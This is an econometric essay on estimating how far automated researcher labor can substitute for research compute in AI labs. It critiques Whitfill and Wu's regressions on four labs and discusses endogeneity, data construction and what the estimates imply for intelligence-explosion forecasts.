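# Endogeneity and small samples in estimates of labor–compute substitution in AI research

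## What the elasticity measures and how it can be estimated

The two main inputs to AI research are the labor of researchers and engineers, who design and code experiments, and research compute, the computing power used to run those experiments. Research compute excludes the computing power used for final training runs and for serving users. The elasticity of substitution between labor and research compute, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. It is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labor when the price of labor relative to compute rises by 1% and output stays the same. The inputs are called complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

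Economists and AI forecasters care about σ because AI systems may soon supply enormous amounts of research labor, while chips take time to build. If σ is below 1 and compute stays fixed, research effort has a ceiling that even unlimited automated labor can't raise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute as a possible bottleneck under this condition, when compute and the models' capabilities are strong complements. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine what σ implies for a "software-only" intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that feeds on itself without new hardware. They find it plausible if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, discoveries would have to make later discoveries so much easier that a constant human staff could also set off the explosion, which they doubt.

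Evidence on this elasticity is limited. Whitfill and Wu's estimates, the first for AI labs, are 2.58 or −0.10 depending on the formula. Such studies have to rely on a handful of labs that choose both their labor and their compute, on figures that outsiders piece together, and on years in which everything grew at once.

### The CES formula and its ceiling

Most of this debate uses the CES production function, a formula for combining two inputs in which σ is the same at every mix (CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution). Let K be research compute, L the number of researchers and F the research effort they produce together. Then

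F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1 − γ), in which each input's share of spending stays constant when prices change.

Take equal weights and choose units so that today's compute, labor and effort all equal 1. Now hold compute at 1 and add researchers:

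| σ | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

The first row is easy to check by hand. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so effort equals 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L). As labor grows, the second term approaches zero and effort approaches 1/0.5, or 2. The first tenfold increase in staff produces most of the possible gain.

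For any σ below 1, equal weights put the ceiling at 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times today's effort, which rises steeply as σ nears 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note skeptical of the bottleneck argument, tabulates ceilings that correspond to 2 at σ = 0.5, 4 at σ = 0.67, 32 at σ = 0.83 and 1,024 at σ = 0.91. An error of 0.1 in estimating σ therefore hardly matters if the true value is 0.3, but it can decide the argument if the true value is near 0.9.

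The results also depend on the weights given to labor and compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at frontier labs. With that weight on compute, a thousandfold increase in labor at σ = 1 multiplies effort by 10 instead of 32, and at σ = 0.7 the ceiling drops from about 5 to about 2.6.

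### Two ways to estimate σ

Nobody observes σ directly. One way to get at it starts from what labs buy. Suppose a lab pays w for a researcher and r for a unit of compute, and wants a given amount of research effort at the lowest cost. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar it spends on researchers must buy as much extra effort as the last dollar it spends on compute, since otherwise it could save money by shifting a dollar across. Write F_L and F_K for the extra effort from one more unit of labor or compute. The condition is then

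F_L/w = F_K/r, or w/r = F_L/F_K.

For the CES formula, F_K = γ(F/K)^(1/σ) and F_L = (1 − γ)(F/L)^(1/σ). Dividing one by the other cancels F:

w/r = [(1 − γ)/γ] × (K/L)^(1/σ).

Raise both sides to the power σ, solve for K/L and take logarithms:

ln(K/L) = σ ln[γ/(1 − γ)] + σ ln(w/r).

If γ is constant, the first term on the right is too, and the equation is a straight line with slope σ. If a researcher's wage doubles relative to the price of compute, a lab with σ = 0.5 raises its compute per researcher by 41%, and a lab with σ = 2 quadruples it. An input-choice regression fits this line to data on labs' compute, headcount, wages and compute prices. The relation is standard in textbooks, and Feder and Antonelli (2026) apply it to capital and labor in whole economies.

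Because F cancels, the analyst never has to measure research progress, which is a large practical advantage. But the method assumes that labs choose the cheapest mix of labor and compute at the prices in the data. If a lab wanted more chips at the going price and could not get them, its purchases would be weak evidence about σ.

An output regression drops that assumption and estimates how measured research progress changes with researchers and compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, for example, the rate at which algorithms improve depends on F, on how good the algorithms already are, and on a penalty for running many efforts in parallel. An analyst using this method needs no prices, but needs a good measure of progress and must separate σ from the growing difficulty of finding ideas and from the parallelization penalty. Good measures are scarce. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate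 for software quality when they estimated a related quantity, the returns to research effort. One of their proxies for effort, a count of papers on language processing, missed ideas that came from computer vision.

Estimating σ from output also requires the ratio of researchers to compute to vary. If both grow tenfold, the CES formula gives ten times the effort whatever σ is, so even a decade of perfect records from a lab that always grew both in proportion could not reveal σ.

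In *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) ran simulations in which the true elasticity was known, and found that fitting the production function and the cost-minimizing conditions jointly worked better than fitting either alone. Doing this for AI labs would require data on labor and compute, the prices of both, and a measure of progress.

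### Endogeneity

Both regressions assume that the variables on the right-hand side vary for reasons unrelated to anything the analyst cannot observe. Economists have distrusted this assumption for eighty years, and the standard reference is *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production* (Marschak and Andrews, 1944). A firm knows much about its own productivity before it decides how many people to hire and how many machines to buy, but the analyst does not. Productive firms tend to use more inputs and also to produce more from the same inputs, so a regression of output on inputs attributes some of the effect of productivity to the inputs. This is an example of endogeneity, a correlation between an explanatory variable and the unobserved causes of the outcome, which biases the estimate.

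In *Production function estimation using subjective expectations data*, Norris Keiller, de Paula and Van Reenen (2026) split the unobserved part of output into productivity that the firm knows about when it chooses its inputs and surprises, such as a machine failure, that come too late to affect the choice. Only the known part causes endogeneity. At an AI lab, the known part might be an early result that convinces management a new training method works. The lab then hires people and rents more chips, and its algorithms improve over the next year. The data include the added inputs and the progress that followed, but not the new method.

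The input-choice regression avoids one version of this problem. If a lab is better at everything, so that each researcher and each chip yields 20% more effort, then F_L and F_K both rise by 20%, and neither their ratio nor the lab's preferred mix changes. But compute-biased change, meaning any unobserved change that makes labs want more compute per researcher at the same prices, can still bias the estimate. Such a change raises γ in the formula, which shifts the regression's constant term. If this happens while compute is getting cheaper, the regression attributes the whole shift in the mix to prices.

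Time series on output, inputs and marginal products cannot by themselves identify the elasticity, however many years they cover. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved this in 1978, in a result cited by Oberfield and Raval (2021) in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, a study of US manufacturing. Identification requires either price movements unrelated to the bias of technical change or assumptions about how that bias evolves.

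Economists have devised many remedies for endogeneity, but they have drawbacks. Griliches and Mairesse (1995), in *Production Functions*, complained that researchers trying to evade the problem had moved to "thinner and thinner slices of data", which made other problems worse. Norris Keiller and colleagues report that two traditional remedies, comparing each firm only with itself over time and using past inputs to predict current ones, generally give implausibly low values for capital's contribution. Oberfield and Raval could divide a census of more than 180,000 plants into slices, but Whitfill and Wu had data on only four labs.

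### The number from manufacturing

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI labs, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, used σ = 0.7 from US manufacturing as a guide, while conceding that it knew of no good estimate for AI research. It concluded that complementarity of that strength would make a software-only takeoff stop after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Forethought tried to reconstruct the reasoning and got a ceiling of about 6 times today's speed, with ρ rounded to −0.4. Using σ = 0.7 exactly gives 5.

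The 0.7 is the estimate for the whole sector in Oberfield and Raval (2014), the working-paper version of the manufacturing study. The published version revised that estimate to between 0.5 and 0.7 and put the elasticity within individual plants at 0.3 to 0.5. The sector's figure is higher because plants that rely on machines gain market share when wages rise, which shifts the sector toward capital even if no single plant changes much.

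An AI lab deciding how to staff one kind of experiment resembles a plant, and a σ of 0.3 to 0.5 would cap its research effort at roughly 1.3 to 2 times today's level, assuming equal weights on labor and compute. If the lab can move people to projects that need less compute, it is more like the sector. Forethought relies on the sector comparison, arguing that labs will settle on whichever line of research makes the best use of abundant labor.

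Forethought has other reasons for thinking the manufacturing number is too low. Labs can run smaller experiments, design them better or stop them early, options with no obvious counterpart in a washing-machine factory. The manufacturing estimates concern the effect of adding workers, whereas automated researchers might also be smarter and faster. The estimates also often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about 2, while forecasts of automated research involve changes of several orders of magnitude. This last point seems the strongest, but it is a reason to doubt any value of σ, high or low.

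Another objection is that most estimates capture only short-run adjustment. This applies less to Oberfield and Raval's study, which compares areas whose wage differences persist for decades, so they interpret their result as a long-run response. Their baseline leaves out the invention of new production methods, and they show that allowing for it would put σ between the baseline and 1. Forethought's guess for AI research, which is informed by conversations with researchers and not estimated by regression, corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1.

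The symbol σ can also mislead, because papers use it for different elasticities. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a σ of 0.61 for substitution between research tasks, in a model where compute runs automated researchers. The model explicitly excludes experimental compute, so the closeness of its 0.61 to Epoch AI's 0.7 does not show that the two agree.

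### Which way an error pushes

An error pushes an estimate toward complementarity when it makes the estimated σ lower than the true σ, and toward substitution when it makes it higher. The terms describe only the direction of the error, so one that turns a true σ of 3 into an estimate of 1.5 pushes toward complementarity even though the inputs still look like substitutes. Noise that is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate only makes it less precise.

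Some errors pull σ toward 1, and these need care. Oberfield and Raval run their regression on spending instead of quantities. Subtracting ln(w/r) from both sides of the cost-minimizing condition gives

ln(rK/wL) = constant + (σ − 1) ln(w/r),

so the slope is now σ − 1. They warn that if high-wage areas also have workers with skills the data miss, the slope shrinks toward 0 and σ drifts toward 1. They suspect a similar pull in their estimates with firm fixed effects (a separate constant for each firm), which run about 0.21 higher than the baseline, because a company with one pay scale for all its plants flattens the wage differences that the method relies on.

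If such an error shrinks the slope by a third, a true σ of 0.4 is estimated as 0.6, which overstates substitutability, and a true σ of 2.5 is estimated as 2.0, which understates it. The direction of a bias toward 1 therefore depends on whether the true σ is above or below 1. Shrinkage cannot move an estimate past 1, so if it is the only thing wrong with an estimate of 0.6, the inputs are complements and the true σ is lower still. Other errors can move an estimate past 1. For example, an error toward substitution can turn a true σ of 0.8, which at equal weights caps effort at 16 times today's level, into an estimate of 1.3, which implies no cap.

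## The regression on four labs' spending choices, 2014 to 2024

Whitfill and Wu fitted the input-choice line to yearly data through 2024 on DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and the Chinese lab DeepSeek (from 2023). Those spans total 25 lab-years, but the main regressions use 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu do not explain the extra two.

The method treats a lab as making two decisions. The lab first decides how much compute to put into training models and serving users, and how much research effort it wants. It then chooses the mix of staff and research compute that provides that effort at the lowest cost. Only the second decision enters the regression, so Whitfill and Wu don't have to explain why labs wanted more research every year. They also assume that AI systems did no research before 2025, which makes human staff the only source of labor. They think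 this assumption is safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

### Where the data come from

Outsiders have no yearly series on any lab's research compute and only patchy data on pay, so the dataset mixes company accounts, commercial databases and guesses.

Headcount data come from PitchBook, a firm that sells data on private companies and provides roughly one figure a year. PitchBook does not separate researchers and engineers from product and operations staff, so Whitfill and Wu use total headcount and assume that the research share stayed constant.

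The best wage data come from financial statements. DeepMind's cover 2014 to 2023, and OpenAI's cover 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit. Both include total spending on staff, which the authors divided by headcount. For the remaining lab-years, they estimated the pay of a "level III" research scientist from job postings, news reports and salary sites such as Glassdoor and levels.fyi, assuming that salary makes up 40% of total compensation. OpenAI's series therefore switches in 2019 from average pay across all staff to estimated pay for one kind of researcher.

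The authors measured the price of compute using hourly rental rates for GPUs, the chips that labs use, and adjusted them for speed, so that r is the price of a single arithmetic operation. They matched each lab to its cloud provider and guessed which chips it was using each year (for OpenAI, Nvidia's A100 in 2022 and H100 in 2024). Labs also own many chips, but the authors argue that in a competitive market the cost of owning a chip would match the rental rate. They concede that Nvidia's dominance makes this market uncompetitive, but point to a comparison by Epoch AI in which the two ways of pricing gave fairly similar results.

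A lab's training compute for a given year is the total for all its models that year, based on Epoch AI's public list of notable models. If the lab released no major model that year, the figure is the same as the previous year's.

Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute, the variable that matters most, by dividing each lab's training compute by three in every year. They took this ratio from a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They call research compute the coarsest of their variables. In a year without a release, the measured ratio of compute to staff changes only when headcount changes, so a lab that increases its staff by 25% appears to cut its research compute per head by 20%.

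All prices are in 2023 dollars. The regressions include firm fixed effects, so they compare each lab with itself over time. Each lab's fixed effect absorbs a constant error in that lab's data, such as counting 30% too many researchers every year, but not an error that changes over the years.

### Raw compute and frontier experiments

The first specification uses the equation derived in the previous section, ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r), and gives a σ of 2.58. If a researcher's wage doubles relative to the price of compute, a lab with this elasticity raises its compute per employee sixfold.

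Whitfill and Wu worried that this version ignores the growing size of AI models. An experiment that was informative about a small model in 2016 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. Their second specification therefore replaces research compute with frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by training compute. Let T be training compute. The number of near-full-size experiments a lab can run is

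E = x × K/T,

where x is the benefit of extrapolating from small runs. If a lab can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000. The authors treat x as fixed, in which case it has no effect on the estimate of σ.

One such experiment costs rT/x. It gets cheaper as chips improve and more expensive as models grow. Putting E and its price into the cost-minimizing condition and solving for K/L gives

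ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T.

This regression adds one variable to the first, log training compute. With that variable included, σ describes substitution between staff and frontier experiments, and its estimate drops to −0.10.

The authors give two measures of uncertainty for each estimate. The clustered standard errors, which allow observations from the same lab to be correlated, are 0.34 for raw compute and 0.18 for frontier experiments. A simulation that adds random noise to each variable, in proportion to the authors' uncertainty about it, gives 0.66 and 0.42. The noise is independent across variables, so the simulation represents scattered errors better than an error that grows steadily over the ten years.

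### Why σ cannot be negative

A negative σ would mean that labs use relatively more staff when staff become relatively more expensive. No lab that minimizes costs would do this. Suppose a lab could produce the same research effort with more people and less compute, but keeps its current mix because the alternative is no cheaper. If wages rise, the cost of the labor-heavy mix rises by more, so it cannot become the cheaper choice. This argument does not depend on the CES formula.

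In the CES formula, a σ of −0.10 makes the exponent ρ about 10.7. With any ρ above 1, the mix at which the last dollar spent on each input adds equally to effort is the most expensive way to get a given amount of effort. The lab would save money by dropping one input entirely, so the derivation of the regression no longer holds.

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the model rules out a negative σ, but they point out that −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0 and conclude that staff and frontier experiments are strong complements. At σ = 0 the ceiling on research effort equals today's level, so a lab that added researchers without adding experiments would gain nothing. Sampling error could well explain a small negative estimate. A wrong equation could also explain it, and the way Whitfill and Wu constructed their measure of research compute gives a specific reason to suspect that.

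### The robustness checks

The appendix repeats both regressions on different samples and with a different price of compute. The brackets show the clustered error, then the simulation error.

| Version | Observations | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 (0.34; 0.66) | −0.10 (0.18; 0.42) |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67; 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46; 0.57) |
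| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45; 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13; 0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56; 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28; 0.42) |
| Adjusted compute price | 27 | 0.89 (0.10; 0.12) | −0.13 (0.12; 0.16) |

Whitfill and Wu also tried an instrument based on local wages, but this barely changed their results. They mention a sample starting in 2022 and other ways of calculating wages and research compute, but give no estimates for these.

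Dropping 2024, when AI may already have been helping with research, makes almost no difference. The DeepMind result is more informative, because DeepMind's wages come from its accounts in every year but the last. It suggests guesses about pay at the other labs did not produce the gap between the two specifications. DeepMind's research compute is still estimated as a third of its training compute, though, so this check can't rule out the one-third rule as a cause of the gap.

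Starting the sample in 2020 weakens the results more. The raw-compute estimate falls by more than one point, and the share of variation that the regression explains drops from 86% to 56%. The frontier-experiments estimate moves further outside the range of possible values. If σ were a stable feature of AI research, leaving out the early years should make the estimate noisier without moving it much. With 16 observations, though, noise alone might explain the shift.

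The estimate of σ in the last row, 0.89, is below 1, so the inputs are complements by the paper's own definition. Yet Whitfill and Wu describe that row's results as "qualitatively similar" and say that every version they tried shows substitutes in raw compute. At equal weights, this σ would cap research effort at roughly 300 times today's level, which is a very loose bottleneck, whereas the original estimate of 2.58 implies no cap.

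The paper gives little detail on the price adjustment. The same figures, 0.89 with an error of 0.10, appear in an online discussion of an earlier version, where a reader had raised algorithmic progress. Better algorithms let a lab run an equivalent experiment with fewer operations, so useful compute has been getting cheaper faster than chips have. The authors agreed and multiplied the relative price by algorithmic efficiency, A, which they assumed doubles every eight months.

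The formula they gave in that discussion corrects the price of compute and leaves the quantity alone. If each operation does A times as much work, the lab's effective compute is AK, and cost minimization implies

ln(AK/L) = constant + σ ln(Aw/r).

Algorithmic efficiency, A, has to appear on both sides of the regression. If it appears only on the right, the price of compute is adjusted for efficiency gains but the quantity is not, which pushes the estimate toward complementarity. The published numbers allow a rough correction. If every series followed a steady trend, the drop from 2.58 to 0.89 would mean that A made up about 65% of the growth in Aw/r. Including A on the left as well adds 0.65 to the 0.89, giving about 1.5. Under steady trends, the corrected estimate is always a weighted average of the original estimate and 1, so the correction moves 2.58 toward 1 but not below it.

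The matching figures suggest that the appendix used the formula from the discussion. If it did, the 0.89 is poor evidence that staff and raw compute are complements. A reasonable adjustment for algorithms still moves the estimate about two thirds of the way from 2.58 to 1.

### What the one-third rule does

The one-third rule sets K/T to 1/3 for every lab-year from 2014 to 2024, so the number of frontier experiments, x × K/T, never varies in the data. Yet the second specification is meant to show how labs trade off staff against frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu admit in a footnote that the resulting estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot.

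Some algebra shows what the regression measures instead. Since K = T/3, the left-hand side is

ln(K/L) = ln T − ln 3 − ln L.

Log training compute appears on both sides of the regression, so it explains itself perfectly and leaves only log headcount to be explained. The coefficient on the relative price, which the authors interpret as σ, is therefore minus the slope of log headcount on the relative price, with training compute held fixed.

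An estimate of −0.10 then means that a doubling of the relative price went with about 7% more staff among a lab's years with equal training compute, after allowing for the lab's constant. In the sample from 2020 onward, it went with about 70% more. The second specification's fit, which explains 98% of the variation, is also less impressive than it looks because training compute is on both sides of the equation.

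This does not make the estimate meaningless. If labs really did keep research compute at a third of training compute, their hiring would be the only margin on which they adjusted, and hiring would reveal σ. In that case the model makes a prediction about headcount:

ln L = constant + σ ln(rT/w).

Here rT/w is the price of a full-size training run measured in researchers' wages. When it rises, labs should shift from experiments to staff, and σ measures how strongly they respond. The slopes on training compute and the relative price must therefore be equal in size and opposite in sign.

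The same restriction applies to the original regression, where the coefficient on log training compute has to equal 1 − σ. With σ at −0.10, it should be 1.10. That would mean headcount fell slightly whenever a lab trained larger models at unchanged prices, which is hard to believe of companies that were hiring quickly as their models grew. The regression estimates this coefficient separately from σ, and Whitfill and Wu do not report it, so readers cannot tell whether the two add up to 1. If they don't, the data reject the specification that produced the −0.10.

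Imposing the restriction would probably change the estimate of σ. Headcount and the price of a full-size run relative to wages both rose over the decade, so a single slope linking them should be positive. It should also be below 1, because compute's share of spending rose in these data. If headcount had grown as fast as the relative price of labor, steady trends and the raw-compute estimate of 2.58 would together imply a σ of about 0.39. This figure is only illustrative, because the growth rates differ by lab. Staff and frontier experiments would still be complements at that value, but adding researchers would allow some gain, whereas a σ of 0 allows none.

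The rule also affects the first specification, though less severely. Because the rule ties research compute to training compute, the estimate of 2.58 measures how training compute per employee moved with prices. Neither regression includes independent data on research compute.

### Did the data understate compute thirtyfold?

A reader of the earlier online version objected that the list of notable models badly undercounts the compute labs use. The paper's method puts OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024 at about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost around $30 million. OpenAI reportedly spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone, more than 30 times as much.

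The authors replied with a short derivation. Suppose true research compute is q times the measured amount. Then the true ratio is qK/L, and moving q to the other side gives

ln(K/L) = constant − ln q + σ ln(w/r).

If q is the same everywhere, ln q becomes part of the constant and the slope is still σ. The slope is also σ if q varies but is unrelated to the relative price. They conceded that the gap should make people less sure of the results, because it showed how little outsiders understand about how labs count research and training.

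The derivation is correct, and it answers the simplest form of the objection. An estimate of γ, the weight on compute, would not be valid, since γ is part of the constant. It is less clear that q stayed unrelated to the relative price, as the derivation requires. That price mostly rose over the decade, so any steady trend in q would violate the condition. If the undercount got worse as compute got cheaper, measured compute grew too slowly and the estimate of σ is too low. For example, if q grew tenfold while the relative price grew a hundredfold, the estimated σ would be 0.5 below the true one, an error toward complementarity. A shrinking undercount would bias the estimate toward substitution.

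Later work on compute budgets explains much of the gap. The one-third ratio came from press reports that listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research in 2024, and Epoch AI used the same reports to break down OpenAI's spending that year. The research figure was amortized over several years. Epoch AI guessed two years, in which case OpenAI would have paid $2 billion for research compute in 2024 and the ratio would be two thirds. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training.

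The $3 billion also covered far more than the models OpenAI released. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), the final runs behind released models cost OpenAI only about $500 million, or 9.6% of its research and development compute spending. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Cheryl Wu, the paper's second author, also co-wrote the 2025 regression paper.

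The regression paper took a ratio from accounts in which "training" apparently included a lot of experimentation, and applied it to a list that counts only the training of particular models. For OpenAI, the right multiplier on the list would have been closer to 9 than to one third. Denain and Wu expect experiments to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the gap would be smaller in operations than in dollars.

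Each lab has its own constant in the regression, so differences in the ratio between companies do not bias the estimate. The authors' reply holds only if the ratio was steady within each lab, or at least did not move with prices. Denain and Wu have data on one period for each of three companies, and only OpenAI is among the four labs in the regression. Their data show that the estimated level of research compute was wrong by a large factor, but not whether that factor changed between 2014 and 2024.

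### Which specification to believe

In the online post that preceded the paper, the authors wrote that if they had to choose, "we would choose the frontier experiments version", and that their evidence on the whole suggested compute could be a major bottleneck. They added that the many problems with the analysis kept them from changing their views much.

In the paper, Whitfill and Wu no longer choose between the two estimates. They call the raw-compute version the baseline and say it has relatively better data, but they also say that each version has advantages and disadvantages. They conclude that compute may remain a bottleneck if progress depends on frontier-scale experiments, and that it matters less if labs can extrapolate from small ones. Readers who cite the paper for only one of the estimates are claiming more than Whitfill and Wu do.

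The argument behind the earlier preference is still in the paper. If the raw-compute model were right, only prices would determine the ratio of compute to staff, so adding training compute to the regression should leave the price coefficient near 2.58. The coefficient fell to −0.10, which counts against that model. The post had a caveat in a footnote that this logic was far from airtight, because an extra control can worsen the bias when both models are wrong.

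The one-third rule makes this test weaker still. If the list of models overstates a lab's compute in some year, perhaps because a model released in January did most of its training the year before, the error raises measured training compute and, through the rule, measured research compute by the same percentage. Because the two then move together, the regression attributes part of the change in the ratio to training compute. Training compute was also rising as compute got cheaper, so the regression attributes less of the change to price. The raw-compute model would therefore fail the test even if it were exactly right, by an amount that depends on how noisy the list is. A proper test would need a measure of research compute that isn't derived from training compute.

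## Labs choose researchers and compute together

A lab plans its hiring and computing budget together, for reasons that outsiders rarely see, and some of those reasons also change what researchers and chips cost. Better data on research compute would not solve this simultaneity problem, which Whitfill and Wu list among the limitations of their study.

To work out which way it pushes, write p for the log relative price, ln(w/r), and add a term u to the input-choice equation for compute-biased change:

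ln(K/L) = constant + σp + u.

With plenty of data, a regression of ln(K/L) on p gives

estimated σ = true σ + cov(u, p)/var(p).

The last term is the bias, the slope of a regression of u on p, which nobody can run because u is unobserved. The bias is toward substitution if labs' unexplained demand for compute rises when researchers get relatively more expensive, and toward complementarity if it falls.

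Suppose the true σ is 0.7, and that whenever the relative price doubles, an unobserved factor also makes labs want 50% more compute per researcher. The bias is then ln 1.5/ln 2, or 0.58, and the estimate is 1.28. If the true σ is 1, the raw-compute estimate of 2.58 implies a bias of 1.58. To produce that bias, each tenfold rise in the relative price must have come with a 38-fold rise in the compute per researcher that labs wanted at unchanged prices. That is a very large shift, though training runs also grew thousands of times larger over the decade.

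In Whitfill and Wu's data, the price of compute fell steeply while wages changed much less, so most of the denominator, var(p), comes from compute. An episode that moves only wages therefore has limited influence on the estimate, while anything that changed along with falling chip prices, such as a steady trend in technology, has a large influence.

### A boom that raises demand for both inputs

Suppose investors become more optimistic about AI and every lab wants 50% more research effort. The CES formula has constant returns to scale, so at unchanged prices each lab minimizes its costs by using 50% more researchers and 50% more compute. The ratio K/L stays the same, u is zero, and the boom causes no bias.

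A general expansion can help estimate σ. Training a researcher takes years, so extra demand may push up wages more than chip prices. The relative price of researchers then rises for a reason unrelated to u, and the resulting shift toward compute is the response that σ measures. Oberfield and Raval point out that estimating relative demand for two inputs requires something that shifts their relative supply, which a general expansion does if it makes researchers scarcer relative to chips.

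Part of the boom since 2023 probably fits this description. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that this spending grew fourfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates that staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Compute grew faster than headcount, so an equal expansion of both can't explain the whole boom. Some of the difference could be a response to prices, some could be compute-biased change, and some could be chips bought to serve users, which are unrelated to σ.

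### A surge of belief in scaling

Suppose a lab becomes convinced that larger experiments are the best way to make progress. It wants more compute per researcher at the same prices, so u rises. If that conviction also raises researchers' pay, u and p move together and the estimate is biased toward substitution.

Labs differ in this conviction, and they change their minds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in December 2025 of rivals who were "YOLO-ing" and said the following February that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some others (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's share prospectus, reports compute commitments of roughly $800 billion by October 2026. By then, Anthropic's staff cost more than $100,000 per person per month (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic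 employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). Firm fixed effects would remove a permanent difference in outlook between Anthropic and OpenAI, but not a change of outlook at Anthropic. The episode is only an illustration, because booming sales also gave Anthropic reason to buy chips.

Compute can also raise pay directly. Recruiters quoted in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an essay on AI salaries by 宁 (2026), justify enormous packages by the cost of computing. If a training run costs hundreds of millions, they argue, someone who improves the training method can save tens of millions. A good researcher is therefore worth more when each researcher controls more compute.

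This makes the relative price depend on the very ratio it is supposed to explain. Let a 1% rise in compute per researcher raise p by δ%, and let s stand for everything else that moves p, including the price of chips:

p = s + δ ln(K/L).

If s and u are unrelated and δσ is below 1, solving this together with the input-choice equation gives

bias = δ(1 − δσ)var(u)/[var(s) + δ²var(u)],

which is positive. With a true σ of 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the estimate is 0.67 if u and s vary equally, and 1.12 if the variance of u is four times as large. In the extreme case where s never varies, the regression returns 1/δ, or 5. It has then recovered the pay rule turned upside down and learned nothing about σ. The large swings in chip prices belong to s, so this particular feedback probably did modest damage between 2014 and 2024.

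Whitfill and Wu describe a related worry in their appendix. Researchers might become more productive, which would raise both their pay and the compute each of them can use. Whether this inflates the estimate depends on σ itself. Let B be the productivity of a researcher, so that L people do the work of BL. The equation becomes

ln(K/L) = constant + σp + (1 − σ) ln B.

Raval (2018) explains the coefficient in *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology*, a study of US manufacturing plants. A plant whose workers become 1% more productive needs 1% more capital to match the extra effective labor, but effective labor has also become cheaper, so the plant uses σ% less capital per unit of it. Capital per worker therefore rises if σ is below 1 and falls if σ is above 1.

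When pay rises with B, the error therefore pulls the estimate toward 1, whether the true σ is above or below 1, provided that B grew more slowly than the relative price. If B rose 0.3% for each 1% rise in the relative price, a true σ of 0.5 would appear as 0.65, and a true σ of about 3.3 would appear as 2.58. Whitfill and Wu's confounder can't make complements look like substitutes unless it also changes the kind of research that labs do, in which case it should be grouped with the belief in scaling.

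### A race for elite researchers

In mid-2025 Meta began staffing a new superintelligence lab. According to 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, Meta hired eight researchers from OpenAI in two weeks, and press reports put its signing bonuses at up to $100 million, which a Meta spokesman denied. 宁 argues that employers in this market bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person.

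A lab that hires defensively employs more researchers than their contribution to its own research would justify at the going wage. Its compute per researcher is therefore lower than prices alone would imply, which makes u negative. Because this happens while wages are rising, the estimate of σ is biased toward complementarity. If wages rise by 50% and the true σ is 1.2, a lab should raise compute per researcher by 63%. If the lab also hires defensively and raises compute per researcher by only 20%, the estimated σ is 0.45.

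The turnover figures that 宁 quotes show how hard it is to recognize such a race in data. Over one year, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, so the bidding left its research headcount almost unchanged. Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150% net, but its compute spending grew faster. The bias depends on whether compute per researcher rose by less than the change in prices warranted, and nobody can check that without already knowing σ. Whitfill and Wu's dataset includes neither Meta nor any year after 2024. Even if it did, its pay data for a typical researcher would miss most of the spending on star researchers.

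A milder race could still have affected the frontier-experiments estimate. Under the one-third rule, headcount is the only quantity that can respond to prices, so labs that hire more people in years when wages are high push the estimate below zero. The estimate is distorted even when staff and experiments grow at the same rate. Suppose a lab expands both by half without training larger models that year. Measured research compute doesn't change, so compute per researcher appears to fall just as wages rise. With accurate data this demand shock would cancel out, but here it pushes the estimate toward complementarity.

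### When labs can't buy freely at list prices

So far every lab could buy as much as it liked at the prices in the data. Suppose instead that a unit of compute really costs a lab m times its list price, counting delays and shortages, and that a researcher really costs h times the recorded wage, counting recruitment, training and management. The lab responds to the true costs, so

ln(K/L) = constant + σp + σ ln h − σ ln m.

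The last two terms are part of u. If m and h are constant within each lab, the lab's fixed effect absorbs them. They cause bias only if they change along with the measured relative price.

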